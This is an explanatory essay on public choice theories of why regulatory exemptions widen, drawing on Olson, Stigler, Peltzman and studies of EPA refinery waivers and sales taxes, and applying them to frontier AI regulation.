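# Why Regulatory Exemptions Widen: Public Choice Explanations and Their Application to Frontier AI

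## What counts as an exemption widening

A regulatory exemption, or carve-out, is a rule that frees a named person, product, use or size class from a duty or ban that would otherwise apply. In *Unrules*, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) searched US federal statutes and regulations by computer and found about one word that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one. They think this undercounts exemptions, because those texts seldom include the individual waivers that agencies grant.

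Regulatory exemptions often grow, a pattern called exemption creep. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medical devices for safety and effectiveness, but a device that is "substantially equivalent" to an approved one can take a lighter route. Coglianese and colleagues cite a 2011 Institute of Medicine report, which found that only 1 percent of devices went through the full review. David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, said that the exception "became the rule". Public choice theory, which studies voters, politicians, officials and lobbies as people who respond to incentives, explains exemption creep in terms of who gains from a wider exemption, who loses, and who decides.

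In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban "superintelligence". Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this chiefly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. A class of legal AI would therefore remain, and firms would have reason to widen it. Critics already dispute which systems the ban would cover. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argued that the listed traits cover systems now in use.

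### The forms an exemption takes

Most exemptions work by category. The text sets out criteria, and anyone who meets them is exempt without asking. A waiver works case by case: someone applies and an official decides. The common forms, with examples from Coglianese and colleagues, are these:

- A listed use. Since 2005 the Safe Drinking Water Act has exempted hydraulic fracturing, the injection of fluid underground to release natural gas.
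- A size threshold. The Affordable Care Act requires businesses with fifty or more full-time employees to provide health insurance, and smaller ones are free of the duty.
- A narrow definition. A federal rule forbids hospitals to flush unused medicines down the drain, but only medicines that count as "hazardous waste", which most do not.
- A waiver granted on application. A drone operator can depart from the Federal Aviation Administration's rules after showing that another way of flying is just as safe.
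- Grandfathering, which spares what already exists. The Clean Air Act of 1970 imposed certain pollution limits on new or significantly modified plants and left existing ones alone.

An exemption created by a narrow definition is the easiest to miss, because the rule may never use the word "exempt". A reader of the rule on medicines could easily think that it stopped hospitals from flushing drugs, but staff still flush most of them. An exemption can also exist without any text. An agency that chooses not to enforce a rule against a firm exempts it for as long as that choice lasts, and the US Supreme Court treats such choices as part of an agency's ordinary discretion.

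### How an exemption widens

The most visible way to widen an exemption is for the legislature to amend the law. Many obligations in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 at first applied to all banks, but in 2018 Congress freed smaller community banks from some of the capital requirements. Such a change leaves a record of the bill, the vote and the date, which gives opponents something specific to contest.

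An agency can also widen an exemption by reinterpreting its wording without changing it. The US Renewable Fuel Standard requires fuel producers to blend in a share of renewable fuel, mostly ethanol. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *RFS Small Refinery Exemptions*, small refineries were automatically exempt through 2010, and EPA could extend the exemption for two years. Since the 2013 compliance year, each refinery has had to petition annually and show "disproportionate economic hardship". Under the approach of a 2011 Department of Energy study, a refinery with only partial hardship would have received no exemption. EPA now grants such refineries a 50 percent exemption, under a policy it adopted in 2020 and reaffirmed in August 2025.

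An exemption can also widen when the standard stays the same but officials grant more of the applications made under it. In August 2025, EPA (2025) decided 175 refinery petitions for 2016 to 2024 and granted 140 of them (80 percent) in full or in part. A year later, EPA (2026) decided 34 petitions for 2025 and granted 29 (85 percent). The share that won a full exemption rose more sharply, from 36 to 53 percent. Two rounds of decisions are too few to establish a trend. A higher grant rate also does not show that officials became more lenient, because the refineries may have been worse off in 2025.

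Finally, an exemption can widen without any change to its text, as more people or activities come to meet its conditions. US securities law lets companies raise money without the registration that a public offering requires if they raise it from "accredited investors", whom the rules presume able to look after themselves. A person qualifies with a net worth above $1 million, an income above $200,000, or a joint income with a spouse above $300,000. These amounts have barely changed since the early 1980s. According to *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership* (Carman, Chin and colleagues, 2025), about 1.8 percent of US households qualified in 1983 and about 18.5 percent in 2022.

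Inflation caused most of this growth. Cooley PubCo (2023), a law firm's blog, reported an estimate by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that only 6.5 percent of households would have qualified in 2022 if the thresholds had kept up with prices. So about 12 of the nearly 17 points of growth came from not adjusting the thresholds for inflation, and the rest came from households growing richer in real terms. The staff expected about 30 percent of households to qualify by 2032 if the thresholds stayed fixed.

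A fixed threshold can widen or narrow an exemption over time, depending on which side of it is exempt. The investor test exempts people above a dollar threshold, so inflation makes more people exempt every year. The health insurance duty exempts firms with fewer than fifty employees, so that exemption would shrink without anyone voting on it if firms generally grew.

People also set out to qualify for exemptions. Around 1980 the EPA allowed small refiners to put up to five times as much lead in gasoline as large ones. *Regulatory Subsidies* (Mannix, 2012) describes how small blending businesses, some with a storage tank and no refining equipment, then incorporated as refiners so that they could sell the high-lead gasoline. The rules allowed this because the EPA's definition of a refinery covered any operation that produced gasoline, so nobody had to lobby for a wider exemption.

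### Measuring it

Three common measures of widening are the number of exempt categories, the share of the activity that is exempt, and the share of applications that officials grant. One can rise while another falls.

Suppose a country requires smoke filters on furnaces but exempts bakeries, potteries and any furnace below a certain size. A ministry can also waive the requirement for a firm that applies. Over the next ten years, parliament ends the exemption for potteries. Meanwhile, firms that replace a worn-out furnace tend to buy one just below the size limit, and more of the other firms apply for waivers.

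| | Year 1 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt categories | 3 | 2 |
| Exempt furnaces, including those with waivers | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Waivers granted | 10 of 20 applications (50%) | 15 of 50 applications (30%) |

The list of exemptions is shorter and the ministry now turns down most applicants, but three times as many furnaces may run without a filter. The furnace count is closer to what the law was for, and the share of activity that is exempt is usually the best of these measures. It is also the hardest to get, since exempt firms often don't have to report anything.

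Another weakness of the approval rate is that applicants respond to it. When firms learn that officials are generous, those with weaker cases start to apply. The rate can then hold steady, or fall as it does in the table, while the number of waivers climbs.

A series can show growth only if it uses the same unit throughout. The SEC staff counted households and found that 18.5 percent met the investor test, while Carman and colleagues surveyed individuals and found that 12.6 percent did. The two surveys also differed in date and in how they asked about income and wealth, so the gap doesn't show that the share fell.

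Partial exemptions also complicate the count. In the EPA's August 2025 decisions, the approval rate was 80 percent if a half exemption counts as a grant, 36 percent if only full exemptions count, and 58 percent if each half counts as half. The number of grants can fall while the exempted volume rises. In the same batch, the EPA granted 24 petitions for 2020 and 21 for 2021, but the exempted volume rose from 770 million to 910 million renewable fuel credits because more of the 2021 exemptions were full.

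### What public choice theory assumes

James Buchanan, the economist who won the Nobel prize in 1986 and did much to found public choice, called it "politics without romance". The romance was what the encyclopedia at Econlib, an online economics library, describes as the conventional "public interest" view, in which officials are benevolent servants who faithfully carry out the will of the people. In *Politics Without Romance*, Buchanan (2003) described public choice as a research programme rather than a discipline, meaning an approach that scholars can apply to different institutions.

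The central assumption of public choice is that people do not change character when they move from a company to a ministry. Writers in the field disagree about how selfish people are. Gordon Tullock, one of its founders, assumed that voters, politicians and bureaucrats are "mainly self-interested". A longer introduction at Econlib assumes that people have mixed motives everywhere. Shoppers and managers sometimes act generously, and officials often have real public purposes. In this view, any differences in how the two groups behave should come from the rules they work under and the information they have.

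The milder version is enough to give each party a motive in decisions about exemptions. A legislator wants to be re-elected, and also cares about party, ideology, committee power and what organised groups ask for. An official has no profit or loss to learn from, but has a budget, a staff and a jurisdiction to protect. A firm wants lower costs, and an exemption is worth most to it when its rivals do not have one. Mannix compares the effect to a tax break, because a firm profits when its compliance costs are well below those of its competitors. Voters have little reason to study the details of fuel policy, because one vote will almost never decide the outcome.

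Public choice explanations do not require anyone to be wicked. Munger (2011), in *Self-Interest and Public Interest*, accepted the finding that the public, politicians and bureaucrats are often public-spirited, but argued that it does not invalidate the theory. The sincerity of many regulators is therefore a weaker objection than it first seems. A stronger objection would be that the incentives do not push people in the direction the theory claims, or that they are too weak to matter.

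Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions come to serve the regulated industry rather than the public the law was meant to protect. It can involve bribery, but an honest official who relies on information from the industry and seldom hears from anyone else can also end up serving the industry. Coglianese and colleagues worry about "unregulatory" capture, in which an agency favours firms by waiving their duties. Such favouritism is harder to see and challenge because US administrative law generally demands more procedure, more disclosure and closer court review when an agency imposes a duty than when it lifts one.

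Growth in an exemption is not by itself proof of capture. In 1973 the EPA exempted ships from certain water-pollution requirements, and for decades vessels discharged ballast water into the Great Lakes, bringing in zebra mussels that clog municipal pipes. An EPA official later explained that the agency had thought this was "not an important area". The agency could make that misjudgement without any industry persuading it. The 2005 fracturing exemption, by contrast, came from lobbying by natural gas producers, and Coglianese and colleagues note that it was not based on any finding that the fluids were safe in drinking water. Even then, Congress granted the exemption, so "capture", which is a claim about regulators, is not quite the right word. A wider exemption may also be good policy. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions*, from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, treats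 frequent waivers as a possible sign that the rule itself is out of date.

### Growing or wandering

Exemptions sometimes shrink. In 1982 the EPA ended the small refiners' lead allowance and held every refinery to the same standard of 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline. In 2011 the SEC stopped counting a person's home towards the $1 million in net worth needed to qualify as an accredited investor. If the pressures to widen and to narrow exemptions were about equal, we would expect some exemptions to be larger after twenty years and others smaller. We can't tell from the well-known cases whether this happens, because people tend to write about the exemptions that grew until little of the rule was left.

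For exemptions to widen steadily, the pressures to widen them must be stronger than the pressures to narrow them, and a theory has to explain why. Only then can we ask whether the same cause would affect frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models and the firms that build them. Public choice theorists look first at how gains and losses are distributed, since a few firms stand to gain a great deal from an exemption while many people each stand to lose a little.

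## Why a few large gainers out-lobby many small losers

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the members of a large group will usually not act for their common interest, even if all of them are rational, would gain from success and agree on what to do. He was disputing an assumption many people make, that a group whose members share an interest will act on it, so that farmers will press for farm aid and consumers for low prices.

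His argument starts from the fact that everyone in a group shares whatever its lobby wins. If a trade association persuades Congress to cut a tax on its industry, firms that never paid dues get the lower tax too. Each firm therefore compares the cost of contributing with how much its contribution would raise its own profits. In a large group that gain is tiny, because one contribution barely changes the chance of success and each member gets only a small share of the winnings. Each member does better to keep its money and hope that others pay, which is the free-rider problem. If most members reason this way, a lobby that would benefit all of them may never form.

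Olson allowed for exceptions. A small group may cooperate, and a large one can if someone forces its members to contribute or gives contributors something others don't get.

### Four firms against 100 million people

Suppose an exemption from a pollution rule saves four equal firms a total of $200 million a year and costs 100 million people $3 each, or $300 million in total. The country as a whole is then $100 million worse off. Suppose too that each $1 million of lobbying, for or against, shifts the chance of the exemption by 5 percentage points. The table covers only the first year's gains and losses, and adds a case in which 400 equal firms share the same $200 million.

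| | 4 firms | 400 firms | 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total at stake | $200 million | $200 million | $300 million |
| At stake for each | $50 million | $500,000 | $3 |
| What $1 million of lobbying is worth to the whole group | $10 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| What it is worth to each member | $2.5 million | $25,000 | 15 cents |

Any one of the four firms would pay the whole $1 million alone because it would expect a net gain of $1.5 million. None of the 400 would do the same, although together they could spend $1 million and get $10 million back. The public has the most at stake in total, but each person has almost no reason to act.

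If the 400 firms split the bill, each would pay $2,500 and expect $25,000 in return. But a firm that doesn't pay lowers the chance of success by only 0.0125 percentage points, an expected loss of $62.50, so every firm is better off not paying, whatever the others do.

Even four firms will spend less than would be best for them as a group. Suppose a second $1 million of lobbying adds only 1.5 percentage points to the chance of success. It would be worth $3 million to the four together but only $750,000 to each, so no firm would pay for it alone. Olson expected small groups to make some voluntary effort, but usually too little.

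The outcome changes if one firm gets 70 percent of the gain and the other three get 10 percent each. The second million is then worth $2.1 million to the large firm, so it will pay for both rounds of lobbying while the others contribute nothing and collect 30 percent of the gain. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. An industry with one dominant firm may therefore lobby harder than an industry of equals.

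The 5-point effect in the example is invented, and real returns are hard to measure. Mitchell (2018), in *Overcoming the Special Interests That Have Ruined Our Tax Code*, cites a study of a 2004 US law that temporarily cut taxes on profits that companies brought home from abroad. Firms gained $220 for every $1 they spent lobbying for it. But that campaign succeeded, and a firm deciding whether to lobby also has to allow for campaigns that fail. Another study Mitchell cites found that a 1 percent increase in lobbying was associated with an effective tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. This relationship can hold only for small changes. Otherwise, even at the low estimate, a firm that paid 35 percent could eliminate its tax bill by raising its lobbying budget by 70 percent.

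### How large groups organise anyway

Large groups do organise. Trade unions, farm lobbies and environmental organisations have millions of members between them. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, noted that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". That name leaves out the exceptions he used to explain the large lobbies of his day. He thought that unions mostly needed compulsory membership to survive. Other large organisations attract members with private benefits and can then spend the dues on politics, so their lobbying is a by-product. Philanthropy Daily gives the example of a calendar of nature photos that goes only to members.

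This explanation is weakest for the groups most likely to oppose an exemption on public grounds. Few people join an environmental organisation mainly for member benefits such as a calendar. Olson wrote that his theory was not especially useful for philanthropic and religious groups, so it gives little guidance on how hard such groups will fight an exemption.

Large groups can also rely on someone who gains personally from organising them. A politician may win votes by taking up a cause, and a campaigner may build a career on it. A wealthy donor can fund the lobbying alone, without needing others to contribute. In the example, a donor who would pay $30 million to stop the exemption expects $1 million of lobbying to bring $1.5 million worth of satisfaction, and so has reason to fund it.

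Widely shared interests have sometimes beaten well-organised industries, and Mitchell lists several cases. Average US tariffs on dutiable imports fell from over 59 percent in 1932 to below 5 percent by about 2010, although they have risen sharply since 2018. Deregulation also opened airlines, freight railways and trucking to competition after decades of protection. Olson's argument therefore describes an advantage for small groups, but does not guarantee that they will win.

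### Why voters do not stop it

Olson was mainly concerned with how lobbies come to exist, as Knowledge Problem's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* points out. Voters outnumber a small lobby, so they could still defeat it at the ballot box without organising. The economist George Stigler explained why they usually don't. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry as a rule "acquires" regulation, which operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now associate it with the idea.

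Stigler compared voting with shopping. A traveller who prefers trains to planes shows it by buying a ticket, and people who never travel have no say. Elections, by contrast, come rarely, include everyone and combine hundreds of issues into one choice. Learning what an oil import quota costs takes time, and a voter who learns it can do almost nothing with the answer. The political system therefore responds to strong preferences, including many held by minorities, and ignores weak ones even when a majority holds them.

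Legislators respond to this imbalance. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, who will all pay to elect someone else. The people who benefit from the refusals each gain a little on ten separate issues, and few of them notice. Stigler wrote that a politician needs a coalition "more durable than the anti-industry side of every industry policy proposal". Industries can offer the votes and resources a party needs. He thought the party itself might organise the members of a very large industry such as agriculture.

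Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where the average rail journey was long, because trucks could not yet compete over long distances. All three patterns held for four-wheel trucks across 48 states and together accounted for half of the variation in the limits. Limits were about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles in the average rail journey. The clearest sign of the railways' influence was in Texas and Louisiana, where trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, could carry 7,000 pounds, while trucks that served only one could carry 14,000.

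Stigler's second test was less successful. He predicted that states would license larger and more urban occupations earlier because they could organise more easily. Across eleven occupations, more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were not robust.

In 1971 Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938, and that the number of licensed trucking firms kept falling while freight grew. These are his best-known examples, but Congress deregulated both industries within about ten years.

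### Where a politician stops

If small groups have such an advantage, it isn't clear why they don't get everything they ask for. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, answered this with a model of a politician who decides how many people to favour and how much to give them. The politician tries to maximise a majority *M*:

*M* = *n* × *f* − (*N* − *n*) × *h*

Here *N* is the number of potential voters, *n* is the number who gain from the policy, *f* is the chance that a gainer supports the politician, and *h* is the chance that a loser opposes him. Support *f* rises with the gain per person, *g*, but each extra dollar adds less. Opposition *h* rises with *t*, the rate at which the policy takes wealth from the losers, and it rises faster as *t* grows.

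The politician keeps transferring wealth until the next dollar wins no more support than it loses. With *B* for the wealth per loser that the policy can reach, which shrinks as *t* rises, this vote-balancing condition is:

*f*′(*g*) = *h*′(*t*) / (*B* + *t* × *B*′(*t*))

The left side is the support the politician wins by giving the gainers an extra dollar. The right side is the opposition the politician provokes by raising that dollar. The gainers would like *t* to rise until raising it further yields no more money, which happens when *B* + *t* × *B*′(*t*) falls to zero. But as that point approaches, each extra dollar provokes more and more opposition, so the politician always stops earlier, even when the gainers' lobby has no organised opponent.

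Suppose a minister can exempt one, two or all three of an industry's plants. The first exemption wins support worth 50,000 votes and loses 10,000 votes. The second wins 30,000 and loses 25,000, and the third wins 20,000 and loses 40,000. The minister exempts two plants, however strongly the industry argues for the third.

Peltzman's result makes exemption creep harder to explain. If the politician has already balanced the votes an exemption wins against the votes it loses, the exemption should stay where it is until something changes that balance. A lobbying advantage explains why an exemption is large, but steady growth requires something that keeps shifting the balance in the same direction, such as opponents losing interest once the law is in force.

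In Peltzman's model, if the losers become better at turning their losses into votes, the politician moves some of them into the winning group. When the losers are the firms that a rule burdens, more effective opposition therefore leads to more exemptions, even if the rule survives for everyone else. Stigler thought that higher organising costs shrink the winning group. Peltzman was less sure, because his model also contains an effect in the opposite direction, and the theory alone doesn't determine which is larger.

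### How waste limits a privilege

In 1983 the economist Gary Becker described the same contest as competition between groups that put pressure on the government. How much each side spends depends partly on the policy's deadweight cost, which is the amount by which the losses exceed the gains. When this cost is higher, the beneficiaries get less for each dollar that others lose, so they press less hard for the policy, and the people who pay have more reason to oppose it.

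In the example, the four firms gain $200 million and the public loses $300 million. Suppose a different exemption gave the firms the same amount but cost the public only $210 million. The firms would lobby as hard as before, but the public's reason to resist would fall by 30 percent. Becker's theory therefore predicts that exemptions with small net losses will beat those with large ones. It also allows for exemptions that do some good, since an exemption from a rule whose costs exceed its benefits has few real losers.

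Lobbies sometimes prefer a more wasteful form of aid, however. *Inefficient Redistribution* (2001), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, explains why farmers might choose price subsidies over less wasteful alternatives. Price subsidies keep people in farming and attract new farmers, and more farmers have more political power to defend the aid in future. By the same reasoning, an exemption that a firm keeps only while it stays in a particular business could preserve the group that lobbies for it.

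*Protection for Sale* (Grossman and Helpman 1992, published as an article in 1994) presents a widely used model in which industry lobbies offer politicians campaign contributions that depend on which policy the politicians adopt. The politicians care about both their total contributions and the welfare of voters. Goldberg and Maggi (1997) tested the model on US trade protection in 1983. The pattern of protection fitted the model, but they estimated that the government gave voters' welfare 50 to 88 times as much weight as contributions.

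The four firms could not buy their exemption at a weight that high. The exemption makes the country $100 million a year worse off, and politicians would want $5 billion in contributions to accept that at 50 to 1. The firms would pay at most the $200 million they gain, which would be enough only if the country lost less than $4 million. Either contributions buy much less than people think, or lobbies get their way mainly through votes, information and jobs, which the model leaves out. *Is Protection Really for Sale?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2008) surveyed the tests and concluded that the standard approach needed strengthening to be convincing.

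### When the losers are organised too

In many disputes the losers are few and concentrated, unlike the numerous, scattered losers discussed so far. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their benefits and their costs fall on a few people or on many, and named the four combinations. The examples here apply his categories to exemptions.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
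|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: refineries seek an exemption from a renewable fuel rule, and ethanol producers fight it | Client politics: four firms seek an exemption that costs everyone else $3 |
| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: a campaigner tries to end the four firms' exemption | Majoritarian politics: a state exempts groceries from sales tax and taxes other goods slightly more |

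Olson and Stigler's argument fits client politics best. In interest-group politics, both sides have enough at stake to hire lobbyists, so the theory doesn't predict a winner. Some of Stigler's evidence supports this distinction. Vets serve a well-defined group of customers, livestock farmers, who would pay more if licensing kept competitors out. States with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later. People in the licensed occupations in his sample were also less likely than those in unlicensed ones to work for businesses, which have the means and motive to oppose licensing.

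Widening an exemption and closing it fall in different parts of the table. The four firms can seek the exemption through client politics, with almost nobody against them. Anyone who later tries to end it needs a large, scattered group to defeat four firms that each stand to lose $50 million a year. *No Free Lunch*, an economics textbook, concludes that when a policy benefits many people but only a few bear its costs, there will probably be too little of it. Wilson thought such policies usually need a skilled advocate who can rouse the public, and he counted the US car-safety and anti-pollution laws of the 1960s and 1970s among them.

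This difference could make exemptions tend to widen even if each decision were evenly balanced on the merits. That tendency depends on the costs staying scattered. An exemption that badly hurts a few rivals leads to interest-group politics, and the firms that comply with the rule have a reason to defend it.

### Why ask for an exemption instead of repeal

Stigler's discussion of oil import quotas helps explain why a firm that dislikes a rule may lobby for an exemption rather than repeal. The quotas cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, and he thought $2.5 billion in cash from the Treasury would have pleased the industry just as much. In his view, refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered the business.

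A firm gains less from lobbying to repeal a rule than from lobbying for its own exemption. Suppose a rule costs each of 400 competing firms $500,000 a year. If Congress repeals it, every firm saves the money, and competition passes much of the saving on to customers through lower prices. If Congress exempts only one firm, its rivals still pay to comply, so prices stay about the same and the exempt firm keeps most of what it saves. It can also undercut its rivals and take some of their customers.

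An exemption that benefits only one firm also avoids the free-rider problem, because no other firm can gain from the lobbying without helping to pay for it. The law need not name the firm. It can exempt "plants built before 1965 on the eastern shore of the lake" when there is only one. US tax law has many exemptions for narrow groups. Most businesses must deduct the cost of equipment gradually as it wears out, but Mitchell lists race horses and motorsports complexes among the purchases that a business can write off faster.

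Removing free riders doesn't by itself make lobbying profitable. If $1 million still raises the chance of success by only 5 percentage points, a firm that would save $500,000 a year can expect to save only $25,000 in the first year, so it will not lobby. Narrow exemptions should be cheaper to win, though, because they give opponents less to object to. In the example, exempting one firm out of 400 would cost the public $750,000, less than a cent per person. If $20,000 of a lawyer's time then raised the chance by 10 points, the firm could expect to save $50,000 in the first year and would go ahead. This is one reason firms that could never afford a campaign against the whole rule can still take up boundary lobbying, which aims to move the line between exempt and regulated activity.

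Obscurity also helps special interests. Mitchell argues that they prefer privileges such as fast write-offs to cash subsidies because few voters understand the privileges. Newspapers and opposition parties pay attention to a proposal to repeal a well-known law, but a change to a definition may be noticed only by people who already work in the field.

Firms that already have an exemption don't necessarily want it to grow. It is valuable to them because their rivals don't have it, so they have the same reason to keep others out that Stigler's refiners had for avoiding cash subsidies. Holders of the small refiners' lead allowance, for example, had nothing to gain when fuel blenders set themselves up as refiners to use it too. Pressure to widen an exemption comes mostly from firms that narrowly fail to qualify and face competitors with lower costs. Whether it widens depends partly on which of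 these groups is better organised.

Many exemptions go to small firms, including the lead allowance and the exemptions from the US fuel-blending rule, although the theory might lead us to expect most to go to the largest firms, which have the most at stake. Stigler found the same pattern in the 1959 oil import quotas, which let the smallest refineries import 11.4 percent of their daily oil input and the largest only 3.8 percent. He explained that political decisions reflect each firm's political strength as well as its output, so small firms have more influence than they would in an unregulated market. An exemption for small firms also covers a smaller share of the industry, so opponents have less to object to. An industry with only a handful of very large firms, such as frontier AI, has fewer small firms to seek such exemptions.

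### When one exemption makes the next more valuable

A government that needs a fixed amount of revenue has to raise the tax rate when it exempts something. Suppose a state needs $5 billion from $100 billion of sales. With no exemptions, it needs a 5 percent tax. If it exempts $20 billion of sales, it needs 6.25 percent on the rest, and if it exempts $40 billion, it needs about 8.3 percent. Assuming that people don't change what they buy, exempting an industry with $1 billion of sales would save its customers $50 million at the 5 percent rate, $62.5 million at 6.25 percent and about $83 million at 8.3 percent.

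Ilzetzki (2018), in *Tax reform and the political economy of the tax base*, models this effect with a government that chooses both the tax rate and the tax base, the range of goods it taxes. All goods are alike, so there is no economic reason to exempt any of them. Firms still seek exemptions because an exemption makes a firm's product cheaper than its rivals', while the cost spreads over the whole economy. As exemptions multiply and the tax rate rises, each exemption becomes more valuable, which gives more firms a reason to lobby. The same economy can therefore be stable with either little lobbying and a broad tax base or a lot of lobbying and a narrow one.

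The model also has a limit, which works differently from Peltzman's. The value of an exemption to its holder grows roughly in line with the tax rate, but the economic waste grows faster. Eventually the waste is so large that the exempt firms' owners would be better off with no exemptions and a low rate for everybody. None of them would give up an exemption alone, since that would cost them a lot and barely lower the rate, but they might accept a reform that ended all exemptions at once. Ilzetzki points to several large reforms that cut both tax rates and exemptions, including the US Tax Reform Act of 1986. He expects such reforms when governments badly need revenue, because a narrow tax base is then harder to sustain.

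This result depends on some of the model's assumptions. If customers switch very easily between taxed and exempt goods, an exemption can be so profitable that its holders never support reform. The model also assumes a working lobby, and Ilzetzki does not try to explain how its members overcome free riding.

Militaru and Stratmann (2014), in *The Political Economy of Sales Taxes and Sales Tax Exemptions*, looked for a link between exemptions and rates in US state sales taxes. In their model, adapted from Peltzman's, a politician who must raise a given amount of revenue seeks votes from one group that wants a lower rate and another that wants more exemptions, and cannot please both. If all states raise similar revenue per person, states with more exemptions should have higher rates.

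No complete list of exemptions existed, so they compiled one from over 8,800 pages of state tax codes, regulations and official guidance. They counted only full exemptions and sorted them into 17 categories, such as food, health and farming, with subcategories. They left out the five states without a sales tax and Hawaii, whose tax works differently. The remaining 44 states each had between 19 and 31 exemptions on this count, and their average tax rate was 5.6 percent.

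They then compared the states' tax rates, controlling for revenue per person and for how broadly each state defined taxable sales. Each extra exemption was associated with a rate 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points higher, a statistically significant result in all eight versions of the calculation. On that estimate, the state with the most exemptions would have a rate 1.2 to 1.8 points above the state with the fewest. A second count, which merged the subcategories into 16 broad groups, gave larger estimates of 0.14 to 0.25 points. All eight were positive, but four were not significant even at the 10 percent level.

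This is limited evidence for a theory of lobbying. The study compares states at about the same time, so it cannot show whether high rates lead firms to seek exemptions or exemptions force states to raise their rates. The second could happen without lobbying, because a state that taxes fewer things must tax them at higher rates to raise the same revenue. The study also counts a grocery exemption, which benefits almost every household, the same as one that benefits a single industry. Testing Ilzetzki's claim that each exemption encourages the next would require following the same states over many years.

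Exempting one firm makes only some regulations stricter for the others. This happens when the law fixes a total, as when a regulator must reach a certain volume of renewable fuel and raises the share required of other refineries to make up for the exempt ones. A safety rule that exempts one firm doesn't get any stricter for the rest, but the exemption can still make them want their own, because they now compete with a firm that has lower costs. They can also cite that firm's exemption as a reason to grant theirs.

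## How case-by-case decisions come to favour applicants

A firm that can't get its whole industry exempted can still apply for its own waiver. The procedure gives applicants several advantages, although having an official decide each case on evidence seems to guard against lobbying. Some of these advantages would remain even if every official were honest.

### What happens to an application

Petitions from small refineries under the US Renewable Fuel Standard follow a typical path. Refineries prove they have met the standard by handing in credits, known as RINs, which they earn by blending renewable fuel or buy from companies with a surplus. A refinery that processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day can ask EPA to excuse it for the year. The limit applies to the plant, not its owner, and according to EPA's *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions*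 (2026), large multinational companies own many of these "small" refineries.

The refinery writes the petition and supplies its own financial figures. The Department of Energy scores the refinery on measures such as how much renewable fuel it can blend, and EPA makes the decision. The decision depends heavily on how much of the cost of credits the refinery recovers by charging more for its fuel. To work that out, EPA would need frequent, detailed prices from every competing seller in each local market, which it doesn't have. The Department of Energy's test of whether a refinery's survival is at risk assumes that it recovers nothing. EPA says this assumption probably overstates the cost but accepts it, so the missing data favours the applicant.

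Outsiders have trouble checking a refinery's petition for an exemption. EPA keeps its analysis of each refinery in a confidential appendix because the refineries say it contains business secrets. An ethanol producer that loses sales when a refinery wins an exemption therefore can't read the figures behind the decision.

Applicants are also better placed than opponents to appeal. A refused applicant knows what it has lost and can go to court. When the burden of an exemption is spread over many people, each can leave it to others to sue, so a lawsuit is unlikely. In the 1970s, US courts made it easier for public interest groups to sue, partly to counter regulatory capture (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, *Rulemaking in the Shade*), but those groups still need money and lawyers.

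Suppose an agency receives 100 applications, of which 50 deserve to succeed, and officials judge 80 percent of each group correctly. They refuse 10 deserving applicants and accept 10 undeserving ones, so they grant 50 waivers, which is the right number. The 10 deserving applicants then appeal, and the court correctly grants all 10 waivers. Nobody appeals against the 10 wrong grants, so the agency ends up with 60 waivers, even though its officials had no bias and the court made no errors. Officials who dislike losing in court may also start to accept doubtful cases, because applicants appeal only refusals.

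Officials can instead face pressure to refuse applications when a wrong approval would cause a visible disaster. An official who approves a deadly drug will take more blame than one who delays a useful drug, so drug regulators have a reason to be too strict.

### When an official hides the evidence

Capture in the strict sense begins when an official learns something that would defeat an application and conceals it. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). Congress can't see a regulated firm's costs, so it relies on an agency that sometimes finds evidence of them. The agency can hide this evidence but can't forge it. If Congress learns nothing, it has to offer terms that a high-cost firm could accept. A low-cost firm then keeps the difference as a rent, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay,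 and would be willing to share some of it with an agency that stayed silent.

The same reasoning applies to a waiver. Suppose an official discovers that a refinery pleading hardship could easily comply. Let *R* be what the waiver is worth to the refinery, *k* the share of each dollar the refinery spends on influence that reaches the official as a benefit, and *s* the official's reward for reporting the evidence. The official has no reason to hide it if:

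*s* ≥ *k* × *R*

The share *k* is well below 1 because a firm can't safely hand over cash and has to offer something less efficient, such as a well-paid job later. If the waiver is worth $20 million and *k* is 5 percent, silence is worth up to $1 million to the official. A value of $20 million for *R* is plausible. Sidley (2026), a law firm that represented a refinery in Krotz Springs, Louisiana, valued its client's disputed exemption at tens of millions of dollars. Agencies don't pay bonuses of $1 million, so *s* has to consist mostly of other things, such as professional pride and the fear of getting caught.

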